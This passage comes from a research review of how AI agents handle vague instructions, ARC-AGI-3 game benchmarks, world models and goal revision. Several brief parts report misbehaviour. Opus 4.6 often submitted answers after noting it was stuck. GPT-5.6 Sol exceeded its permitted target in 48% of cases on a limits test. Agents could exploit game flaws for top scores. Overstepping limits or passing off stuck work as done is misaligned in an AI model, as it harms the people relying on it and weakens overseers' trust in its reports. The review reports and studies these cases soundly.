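An agent that doesn't ask for missing information may not have noticed the gap, or it may have noticed and guessed. To tell these apart, Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. OpenAI's models mostly failed to notice the gap. They formed a wrong belief and acted on it confidently, so being able to ask made little difference.

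Noticing a gap often takes exploration. When Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not look at the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Wording matters too. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be more damaging than deleting it, because agents often confidently assumed which file was meant.

Opus 4.6 more often submitted an answer after writing in its reasoning that it was stuck. This happened in 45% of what Trinh and colleagues classed as its alignment failures.

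An agent can choose the right option by luck without having worked out what the user wants. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on planning trips for simulated users who revealed their preferences only gradually and indirectly, for example by mentioning a packed schedule when they wanted a direct flight. No model uncovered more than 31% of the preferences by asking. GPT-4o scored 0.33 out of 1 when it could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, and 0.71 when it could recommend several. The improvement came from having more guesses, as the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. To check for this kind of luck, *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 successful runs to see whether the agent had enough information to identify the right item before selecting it.

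Agents also ask questions and then fail to use the answers. In the single-choice version of UserBench, Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered more preferences than any other model but scored slightly below GPT-4o. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe how Qwen 3 Coder was told which file to change but still searched the code until it found that file itself. In Pu and colleagues' tests, a language model judged that GPT-5.2 had misinterpreted the user's reply in 30% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked a question.

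Each failure needs a different remedy. Encouraging an agent to ask questions helps if it can already recognise gaps in an instruction. Otherwise, the agent mostly asks needless questions, as Llama did. Training can improve an agent's ability to recognise gaps. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, although each test set had only 30 tasks.

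*CLEAT* (2026) describes another training method. In one test set, the resulting agent asked for clarification on 86% of the vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions together, it was right about whether to ask 84% of the time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) considers both whether users can answer a question and how much the missing detail affects success.

### Instructions spread over several turns

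People often give an instruction in pieces, adding details as they think of them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. The models received each instruction either in one message or a piece at a time. Spreading the instruction over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39%. Putting the same pieces in a single message gave 95% of the original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to lower scores.

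Most of the loss was in reliability. The models' best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. They tended to attempt a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then to rely on that answer after later messages had shown it to be wrong. The earlier messages were still in the context window, so this differs from an agent losing an instruction during a long task.

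Reminders helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 when the whole instruction came in one message and 59 when it was split across several. Adding a final message that repeated everything the user had said raised the 59 to 77, but in a real conversation nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Repeating everything at every turn avoids that problem, but it raised the score only to 65.

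More recent models still have this problem, though some less severely. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports a similar comparison of five models, in which spreading out the instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by 19.3 percentage points and that of OpenAI's newer Luna by 13.7. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models on answering questions using a search system. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest but still lost an average of 5.4 points. The two papers used different tasks, so the smaller drop is not evidence of further progress.

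Models can also break earlier work when they try to meet later requirements. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote programs while the requirements grew over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, so current ones may well do better.

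### What simulated users leave out

In most of these experiments, a language model plays the user. This makes it affordable to run thousands of conversations under the same conditions, but the simulated user starts with a complete goal. Real people often work out what they want as they go along, and may only realise that something is wrong when they see a first attempt. A rough draft might help them clarify their goal more than a question would, but it has no such benefit for a simulated user whose goal is already fixed.

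Simulated users also reply at once and never lose patience, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be more cooperative than real ones. Laban and colleagues think their experiment probably understates the problem, because their simulated users always supply all the necessary information eventually and rarely go off topic. However, a real user who sees the model making a false assumption can correct it immediately, whereas their simulated users mainly reveal the next piece of the instruction.

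The disruption caused by an agent's questions is especially hard to simulate. The busy executive in Pu and colleagues' study existed only as a note in the agent's prompt, so no one's work stopped when the agent asked a question. Their results show how an agent responds to being told that questions are disruptive, but not how many questions a real executive would want it to ask.

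## Finding the goal of an unfamiliar environment

An agent that has to win an unfamiliar game without being told the goal must act, watch what changes and work out which outcome counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems handle new problems, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure this ability. In its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to find the rule that turned one grid of each pair into the other. Those tests provided all the evidence at the start, whereas ARC-AGI-3 players have to obtain it by playing.

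### How the games are built

The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test with 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and takes one action per turn. Depending on the game, the player may be able to press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The game doesn't advance until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nothing on the screen explains the rules or how to win.

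The games have codes for names because a descriptive name might give away the goal. In cd82, one action rotates a container and another applies paint. The player wins by using these actions to copy a pattern in the top left of the screen, but has to discover what the actions do and that the pattern is the target.

Each game has at least six levels. The opening level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers relied only on basic knowledge that people share, for example that objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclose other shapes, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They left out numbers, letters, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game new. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at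 most half as long as two separate programs combined. Except in some opening levels, random play should win no more than once in 10,000 tries.

The foundation then tested each game on about ten members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level at their first attempt, and the developers revised games that did not qualify.

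This is the basis for the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, which does not mean that most people solve every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. People finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

Those 25 games form the public set. A semi-private set of 55 games is for testing commercial models. The foundation has to send these games to the companies' servers, so it requires them not to keep the data and accepts that some may leak. A fully private set of another 55 games is for an open competition.

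Scores on different sets are not directly comparable. The technical report describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize now considers the public games harder than the semi-private ones and expects systems to score lower on the public set. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public set (13.3%) than on the semi-private set (7.8%).

### Scoring an agent against people

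An agent's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. Thinking and using tools don't count as actions. For each level, the human baseline *h* is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, the baseline is the slower of the middle two. An agent that needs *a* actions receives a level score of

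*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

Because the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. To save money, the foundation ends an official run when an agent has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, since completing the level would then earn only 4%.

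Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels, of which the agent completes the first *k*, the game score is the smaller of

(1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

and

(1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

An unfinished level scores zero. The second expression prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The overall score is the average over all games.

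Suppose a game has five levels, fewer than the real ones. An agent matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 4.75/15

or about 32%. Matching the baseline on levels 3 and 4 as well would have given it 10/15, or 67%. The extra actions on those two levels therefore cost it slightly more than failing the last level did.

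ARC Prize changed these rules on 14 April, soon after launch, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Until then, the baseline was the second-best human on each level, and no level could score more than 100%. In at least one game, an unlucky early choice could put that baseline out of reach, however well someone played afterwards. A player who fell short of the baseline on one level would also have scored below 100% overall, even after beating it by a wide margin on every other level. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The formula printed in the technical report applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the report's text and ARC Prize's current rules both set the maximum at 1.15.

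An agent can score 100% without matching the human median on every level, because the bonus for fast play on some levels can offset slower play on others. In the five-level game, an agent that used 7% fewer actions than people on the first four levels could use almost 20% more on the last and still score 100%. The foundation's description of 100% as matching or beating the human median on every level is therefore slightly too strong.

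The forum user momom2 objected that the foundation had chosen its measure to guarantee high human scores and penalise anything below human level, making the result close to a yes-or-no answer. The yes-or-no claim is overstated, since level scores can fall anywhere between 4% and 115%. But the human baseline does leave out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48%. By that estimate, an AI system that scores 60% does better than the average tester, even though the scale makes it look well short of human performance.

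### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best commercial model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5% on the semi-private set. Later models scored lower, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why. The models often identified what an action did but not how it helped reach the goal. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never connected either action with the target pattern and scored 0%, whereas eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished it. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply.

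Scores rose quickly from the summer onward. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The standard harness gives every model the same minimal software, while the adapted harness uses the memory features that the model's developer provides.

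| 2026 | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Adapted | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Adapted | 99.9% |
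| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Adapted | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 79% |

For Fable 5.2, Mowshowitz gave 79% in November and Faisal 81.2% in December. It led the standard ranking on either figure.

On the semi-private games with the standard harness, the best score therefore rose from 0.5% to about 80% in eight months. Some coverage made the progress look more abrupt. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which the site had itself published, between 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the adapted harness and Sol's from the standard one. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

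GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It reduced each game to a short set of logical rules in its notes. It could hardly have played this efficiently by trying actions at random.

Entrants in the open competition have to release their systems as open source, and the systems run without internet access on limited hardware, so they cannot use the largest commercial models. In a trial competition in the summer of 2025, Tufa Labs, a research company, won with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its system used a neural network to learn which actions were likely to change the screen, then used this to explore widely to find a win. By June 2026, the team's entry was a small open language model that played by writing and running Python code, and it earned the team a milestone prize from ARC Prize. The team won the main competition in December with 72.56%. Nobody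 claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which required 100%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another such entry, in which agents look for a game's goal by testing guesses about the game in short batches of actions. They record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available after earlier steps have left the context window. The system ran on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is higher than Tufa Labs' winning score, but the final ranking used a private leaderboard.

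### What counts as a fair harness

The foundation bases its case for a common harness on its definition of general intelligence as a system's ability to handle problems it was not specifically prepared for. Its human testers received no training or advice about the games beforehand. A harness written for these games would bring some of its designers' understanding into the test, so the score would partly measure that understanding. As an extreme example, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

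Its early experiments supported this concern. Outside researchers built harnesses around three public games, and the foundation then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let the model search its history of actions with Python code. On a variant of the game tr87, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On bp35, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had worked on neither game, so the results show that gains carry over unevenly, although *ARC-AGI-3* presents them as clear evidence that gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The game bp35 is also hard for people, and only two of 14 finished it.

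OpenAI objected in July to how ARC Prize's harness handled ordinary memory. OpenAI's models reason privately before they act, and in its own products they can consult that reasoning later in a task. ARC Prize's harness discarded the reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit leaves room for at most 42 screens, and some games take hundreds of actions. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports a later experiment in which the same model scored 85.1% on the public games, with a harness that added 50 lines of instructions and required the agent to predict the result of each batch of actions.

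The standard harness gave the model some memory. Its prompt included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so a model could keep notes in its replies until the oldest messages dropped out. But a model trained to rely on its private reasoning may not write notes good enough to replace that reasoning. People playing the games could remember their earlier thinking, so although ARC Prize gave people and models the same information about each game, they did not have equal means of learning from it.

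OpenAI's two settings also contain nothing about grids, levels or puzzles, so they don't raise the problem the foundation identified. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests and co-founded the foundation, accepted much of this. According to Noqta, a technology blog, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed "general-purpose API settings available to all API users". This is consistent with the technical report's prediction that AI companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into the services they sell. ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of harness separately, on the grounds that they answer different questions.

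The November results show why it is useful to have both scores. With the adapted harness, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%, so the test barely separates them. On the standard harness they scored 49.8% and 70.3%, both behind Fable 5.2. The standard score still distinguishes between models, but it partly measures how well each one keeps notes in an unfamiliar format. The adapted score is a better guide to what users of the developer's own software can expect. It also depends less on reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard one.

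The adapted results are more relevant to the narrower question of whether agents can discover a game's goal. An agent that finds the goal and then loses its notes has a memory problem, and a low score would wrongly suggest that it never understood the game.

### What an agent learns when it wins

The prompt for the official tests begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." ARC Prize gave the human testers the same prompt. The technical report lists "goal-setting" among the abilities being tested, which it describes as choosing desirable states without explicit instructions, guided partly by an agent's own "intrinsic drive". But the prompt already gives the agent its aim, leaving it to find out which state of the grid counts as winning. ARC Prize's September description, identifying target states "with only sparse rewards", fits the test better.

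The game also confirms correct guesses. After each action, the agent receives the new grid and the number of the level it is on. An increase in that number shows that the agent has just met the winning condition. A wrong guess usually wastes only a few actions. The agent told to cut the cloud bill has no such signal, because the bill also falls when the agent makes cuts the company would not want.

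Completing a level shows an agent that its actions worked but not why, so it can carry a mistaken theory into the next level. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking moved its character instantly to another place. The level was forgiving enough for it to win anyway. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered, finishing with 2.04% for the game. Later levels count for more partly because an agent is less likely to complete all of them with a mistaken theory.

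The foundation's selection of games also limits the kinds of goal an agent meets. The developers revised or dropped any game that people couldn't work out how to win, so at least two newcomers guessed every winning condition in the test from the screen. An agent that does well must have similar expectations about what a goal looks like, for example that a pattern in the corner is there to be copied. These expectations are very general and wouldn't tell an agent why a particular company keeps its old contracts.

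Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because the score combines finding the goal with reaching it. An agent has to do both well to score near 100%, but one that sees the goal immediately and plans badly can use as many actions as one that searches for a long time and then plays perfectly. For human players, the foundation estimates how many actions exploration takes by comparing the best first attempt with the shortest solution available to someone who already knows the rules.

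People also disagree about how far such results extend beyond games. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" the test. According to The Next Web, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and welcomed its use of explicit rules to represent the games. But he thought the main unknown was how robust that ability is, and he expected the model to do best on tasks where answers can be checked. ARC-AGI-3 is such a task, because the game registers whether the agent has won.

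OpenAI uses a separate test to measure whether an agent respects limits on how it may reach a goal. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. ARC-AGI-3 has no equivalent restriction. If people need 20 actions to complete a level, an agent that uses a flaw in the game to win in two receives the maximum score for that level.

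## Learning how an environment works and adjusting to change

An agent that knows what counts as success still has to work out which actions lead to it. To do this, it needs a world model that lets it predict what its actions will do. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of over 400 works, distinguishes three levels of ability. At the lowest level, an agent predicts only the next step, for example that switching off a machine will end its hourly charge. At the second, it chains predictions to compare whole plans before acting. At the highest, it revises the model when its predictions keep failing and a new plan would not help. The same agent may work at different levels at different times.

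### Learning by experiment

In a game with fixed rules and no randomness, a single observation can rule out a theory for good. *Memento 3* (2026), which describes a system that plays ARC-AGI-3, treats learning this way. Each observation removes the models it contradicts and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged.

Suppose an agent thinks a door opens when the player touches the red tile (50% likely), the blue tile (30%) or both (20%). It touches the red tile and the door stays shut. That rules out the first theory, so the other two rise to 60% and 40%. Touching the blue tile will now open the door under either theory. The agent can finish the level, but it still won't know whether the red tile was necessary, which could matter on a later level where the red tile is hard to reach. How much an action teaches the agent is therefore separate from how much progress it makes.

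An agent that always uses the best method it knows will never find a better one, but experiments take time and money. Suppose a nightly job costs $10 on a familiar type of server, and an untried type would cost either $6 or $18, with equal probability. Trying it for one night costs $12 on average, or $2 more than usual. Half the time, the agent will find that the new type is cheaper and save $4 on each remaining night, for an average saving of $2 a night. If one night remains after the trial, the agent breaks even on average, but with 29 nights left it gains an average of $56. Experiments therefore tend to be worth most early in a long task. They may also be worth repeating if conditions could have changed since the last one.

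### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that, at least in simple environments, an agent that is good enough at achieving sufficiently long goals must have learned how its environment works, not just which actions work. Anyone who sees how such an agent responds to different goals can calculate from its choices how the environment behaves.

The theorem concerns environments with a limited number of states, in which taking an action in one state leads to another with some fixed probability *P*. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. A robot that has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger has a goal of depth three.

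Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance. An agent meets a regret bound δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of that depth or less,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent reaches a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time.

The proof works by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose restarting a crashed server works 80% of the time, but only the agent has had the chance to learn this. A researcher gives the agent a goal it can meet if either at most *r* or more than *r* of the next ten restarts succeed, and the agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. A good agent bets on more than seven successes when *r* is 7 (a 68% chance) and on at most eight when *r* is 8 (a 62% chance). Because the agent switches its bet at eight out of ten, the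 researcher estimates the probability that a restart succeeds at 0.8. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole world model.

An imperfect agent may change its bet too early or too late, but the regret bound limits how far off it can be, because betting on a much less likely outcome would break the bound. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

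Each trial takes two subgoals and the initial choice takes one, so a goal of depth 21 allows ten restarts. If δ is 0.1, the error in the server example is then at most 0.13. At depth 201, which allows 100 restarts, the error is at most 0.04.

This result does not apply to agents that pursue only one-step goals, because they need to know only which action is best. If restarting a server works 80% of the time and reinstalling its software works 60% of the time, the agent restarts it. It would do the same if the figures were 99% and 1%, so an observer can infer from its choice which action is more likely to work but not the probabilities. Richens and colleagues constructed a one-step agent that is optimal whatever the value of *P*, so its behaviour reveals nothing useful about *P*.

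They also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. The environment had 20 states and five actions, and every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the environment's full state, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. A company's cloud account can break all three assumptions. The agent can't see why the lawyers keep renewing the archive's storage contract, deletion may be permanent, and the provider changes its prices. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

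Adjusting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose a server's memory always fills up at the same time as its responses slow down. An agent can predict both perfectly without knowing whether one causes the other. But to predict whether adding memory will speed up the responses, it needs to know whether the full memory is causing the slowdown. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

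### Writing the rules as a program

Language-model agents often keep what they learn as notes in ordinary prose, which can be vague and hard to test. A program makes definite predictions, so software can check it against everything the agent has seen. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness built around this idea:

1. The agent writes a program that identifies the objects on the screen and predicts what each action will do to them.
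2. The harness replays every recorded action through the program and reports any result the program gets wrong. This includes wins and losses, so it also tests the agent's theory of the goal.
3. The agent chooses a target, and the harness searches inside the program for actions that would reach it. The target may be to finish the level, or to create a situation that would test an uncertain rule. The search costs no moves in the game.
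4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first result that differs from the program's prediction.

In the ARC-AGI-3 game ls20, for example, an agent's program might predict that a key will stay orange, but the key turns blue. The harness then abandons the rest of the plan, and the agent can add a rule for whatever changed the colour.

The researchers compared Schema with each model's ordinary programming harness, which already let the model keep notes and run code. All scores are for the 25 public games.

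| Model | Programming harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

These results are cleaner than those in the July announcement, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). Its headline score of 98.98% combined two models. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed any game on which Opus scored below 80, and the researchers kept the higher score.

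Opus 4.8 played the ten hardest games with the full Schema system and with one part removed or replaced at a time. The full system scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with prose lowered the score to 58.8%, removing the replay checks lowered it to 62.3%, and removing the planning tools lowered it to 59.2%. The score fell most, to 52.4%, when the agent no longer stopped after a failed prediction. In one level of ls20, the agent assumed that it could reuse refuelling stations that worked only once. It continued its plan for 42 actions after the first failed prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

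An accurate model has limited use if the agent plans badly. On another level of ls20, the version without planning tools had a program that correctly predicted all 252 recorded results, but the agent worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions. The full system took 65.

A program can pass the replay check and still be wrong. One that simply listed every past screen would pass, but it couldn't predict a new one. One remedy is to keep looking for shorter, more general rules. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an earlier agent that combined replay checks with scheduled simplification. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports on a system that recorded 742 concepts across the public games and withdrew 143 of them as it revised its models.

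Schema's results on two other tests suggest that careful modelling helps later. DiG-bench consists of text games with hidden rules, in which wrong answers can lose the player lives. On its 21 public games, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 19 and lost 34 lives with Schema, compared with 11 wins and 96 lives lost in a basic harness. Among levels that both versions completed, Schema cost more at first but less from the ninth level onwards. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, the agent learned at around action 2,600 that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, in a different room, it used this rule to plan a 38-step route to a gem, and every step went as predicted.

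### Newer models and hidden games

Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use that knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's results weaken the claim that they need a harness. ARC Prize found that the model reduced each game to logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. It did this without a harness that required it to write programs. *Algebraic World Model* lists a score of 100% on the public games for Astra with only its developer's memory features.

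The test also cost less when Astra did more thinking. In the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. It needed fewer actions at maximum effort, so the harness called the model less often.

Frieder's system for the 2026 ARC Prize competition kept its world model in files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Recording rejected guesses matters because an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning might otherwise test the same wrong idea again. Its agents had no learned strategy for exploring and did no training on the test games, so everything they learned about a game had to be in their files or their current context.

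Its leaderboard score of 75.56% can't be compared directly with Schema's scores of about 99%, because the competition uses its own private games and limits hardware. Schema, *Memento 3* and *Algebraic World Model* report results on the 25 public games, which have been available since March. Astra's scores in the standard harness are for the semi-private set. *Algebraic World Model* reports using 43% as many actions as the human baseline, but in 22 games the official run followed earlier, unofficial sessions, so the agent may have done some of its exploring before the count began.

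High scores on the public games probably don't come mainly from memorising them. *Continual-ARC* (2026) describes 28 new games that agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for ARC Prize's game engine. Opus 5.5 solved all 112 levels it played, though it may have found them easier because the same model had written the rules, and no human has played the games. But a Kimi model from another company, Moonshot AI, solved 27% of the levels in the 25 games the researchers kept and 33% in the public games, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

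### When the rules change

New levels in ARC-AGI-3 often add rules, but what the agent learned earlier usually remains true. Real environments also change in ways that make old knowledge false. In week three of the cloud-bill task, the provider raises its charge for sending data. A program that used only the new price would fail Schema's replay check because it would get the first two weeks wrong. The agent would have to write a program that uses the old price before the date of the change and the new price after it.

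The agent would also need to distinguish a change from bad luck. Suppose file transfers normally fail 5% of the time, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the provider has altered the service so that 90% now fail. After one failed transfer, the probability that the service has changed is 2%. After two in a row it is 24%, and after three it is 85%. Stopping at the first failed prediction works well in a game without chance, but here it would interrupt the agent about once in every 20 transfers even if the service had not changed.

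Warrier and colleagues designed WorldTest in 2025 to measure what an agent has learned about an environment separately from its success at any one task. The agent first explores without a goal or a score, then faces a task in a related but different environment. AutumnBench, their set of tests in this format, has 43 small grid worlds and 129 tasks. Each task requires the agent to fill in hidden parts of a sequence, plan, or recognise a change in the environment's rules. The 517 human participants did better than the three leading models tested, and giving the models more computing power helped in only some of the worlds. These were 2025 models, so the gap may well have narrowed since.

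Two tests from November 2026 are closer to office work. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), an agent reads a company's documents and writes the files for a customer-support bot, which then answers customers using only those files. The documents contain outdated, draft and lookalike versions of the rules. A language model checks which rules ended up in the bot's files, and a rule counts only if its decisive value is there. For instance, a refund rule without its deadline would not count. This tests an important part of adaptation, removing old information as well as adding new.

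*AGIBenchmark* (2026) compares how agents perform under normal conditions with how they perform when something is altered. In one condition, the agent receives an ambiguous reply, and the test records whether it then makes a query. For example, an agent that can't tell whether a payment went through should look it up before paying again.

### What should stay fixed

An agent that can revise anything in response to new evidence might also revise its goal. Different kinds of evidence justify different changes, as the cloud-bill task shows:

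| What the agent might change | Example | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | The price of sending data | An invoice showing a different price |
| A plan | Moving work to a distant data centre | New prices that make the move a loss |
| A subgoal | Finishing the move by Friday | The move no longer lowers the bill |
| Its interpretation of the request | Whether "cut our cloud bill" covers the archive | Evidence of what the company wants |
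| The goal | Lowering the bill | A new instruction from the company |

Wang and colleagues assign these changes to the two loops introduced earlier. The inner loop repeats the original instruction and keeps an explicit list of current goals and subgoals. It also checks whether the agent's actions are moving away from them and, if so, makes the agent plan again. If that fails repeatedly, the outer loop can restate the goal, divide it into different subgoals, or ask a person. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent that combines the two loops' jobs will be either too rigid or free to change its objective without control. They also suggest using the world model to simulate the effects of a revised goal before adopting it.

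They take the idea from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics. Ashby was explaining how an animal keeps certain quantities, such as its body temperature, within the limits it needs to survive. When its usual behaviour fails to do this, the animal changes its behaviour, but the limits stay the same. Wang and colleagues allow the outer loop to change the limits as well.

Ashby's version is the safer default for an agent working on someone else's behalf. Repeated failure is evidence that the agent's model or plan is wrong, or that the task is impossible, but it is weak evidence of what the person wants. If the cloud bill keeps rising, the agent has reason to check the prices again and then tell the head of finance that the target may be out of reach, but not to decide that slowing the increase was the real aim. The outer loop is still useful for reconsidering how the agent interpreted the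 request. If the lawyers object to a planned deletion, the agent has learned something about what the company meant and should change its interpretation. An agent that waited for repeated failure would miss the need for this change if the bill was falling on schedule.

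## How errors accumulate over a long task

An agent with the right goal and an accurate world model can still fail because of one small mistake in a long series of actions. In the simplest model of this, a task has *H* steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before:

P(task succeeds) = *p*ᴴ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, while one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. Over 500 steps, the first agent would succeed less than 1% of the time and the second 61%.

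People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", which referred to language models that produce text one piece at a time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue instead that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to. They define the horizon length *H*ₛ as the number of steps that a model can complete with probability *s*. Under the same assumptions,

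*H*ₛ = ln *s* / ln *p*

When *p* is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.5% makes little difference on a test of single steps, but it extends the even-odds horizon from 69 steps to 138. Scores on short tests can therefore level off while agents complete longer and longer tasks.

### Catching and repairing mistakes

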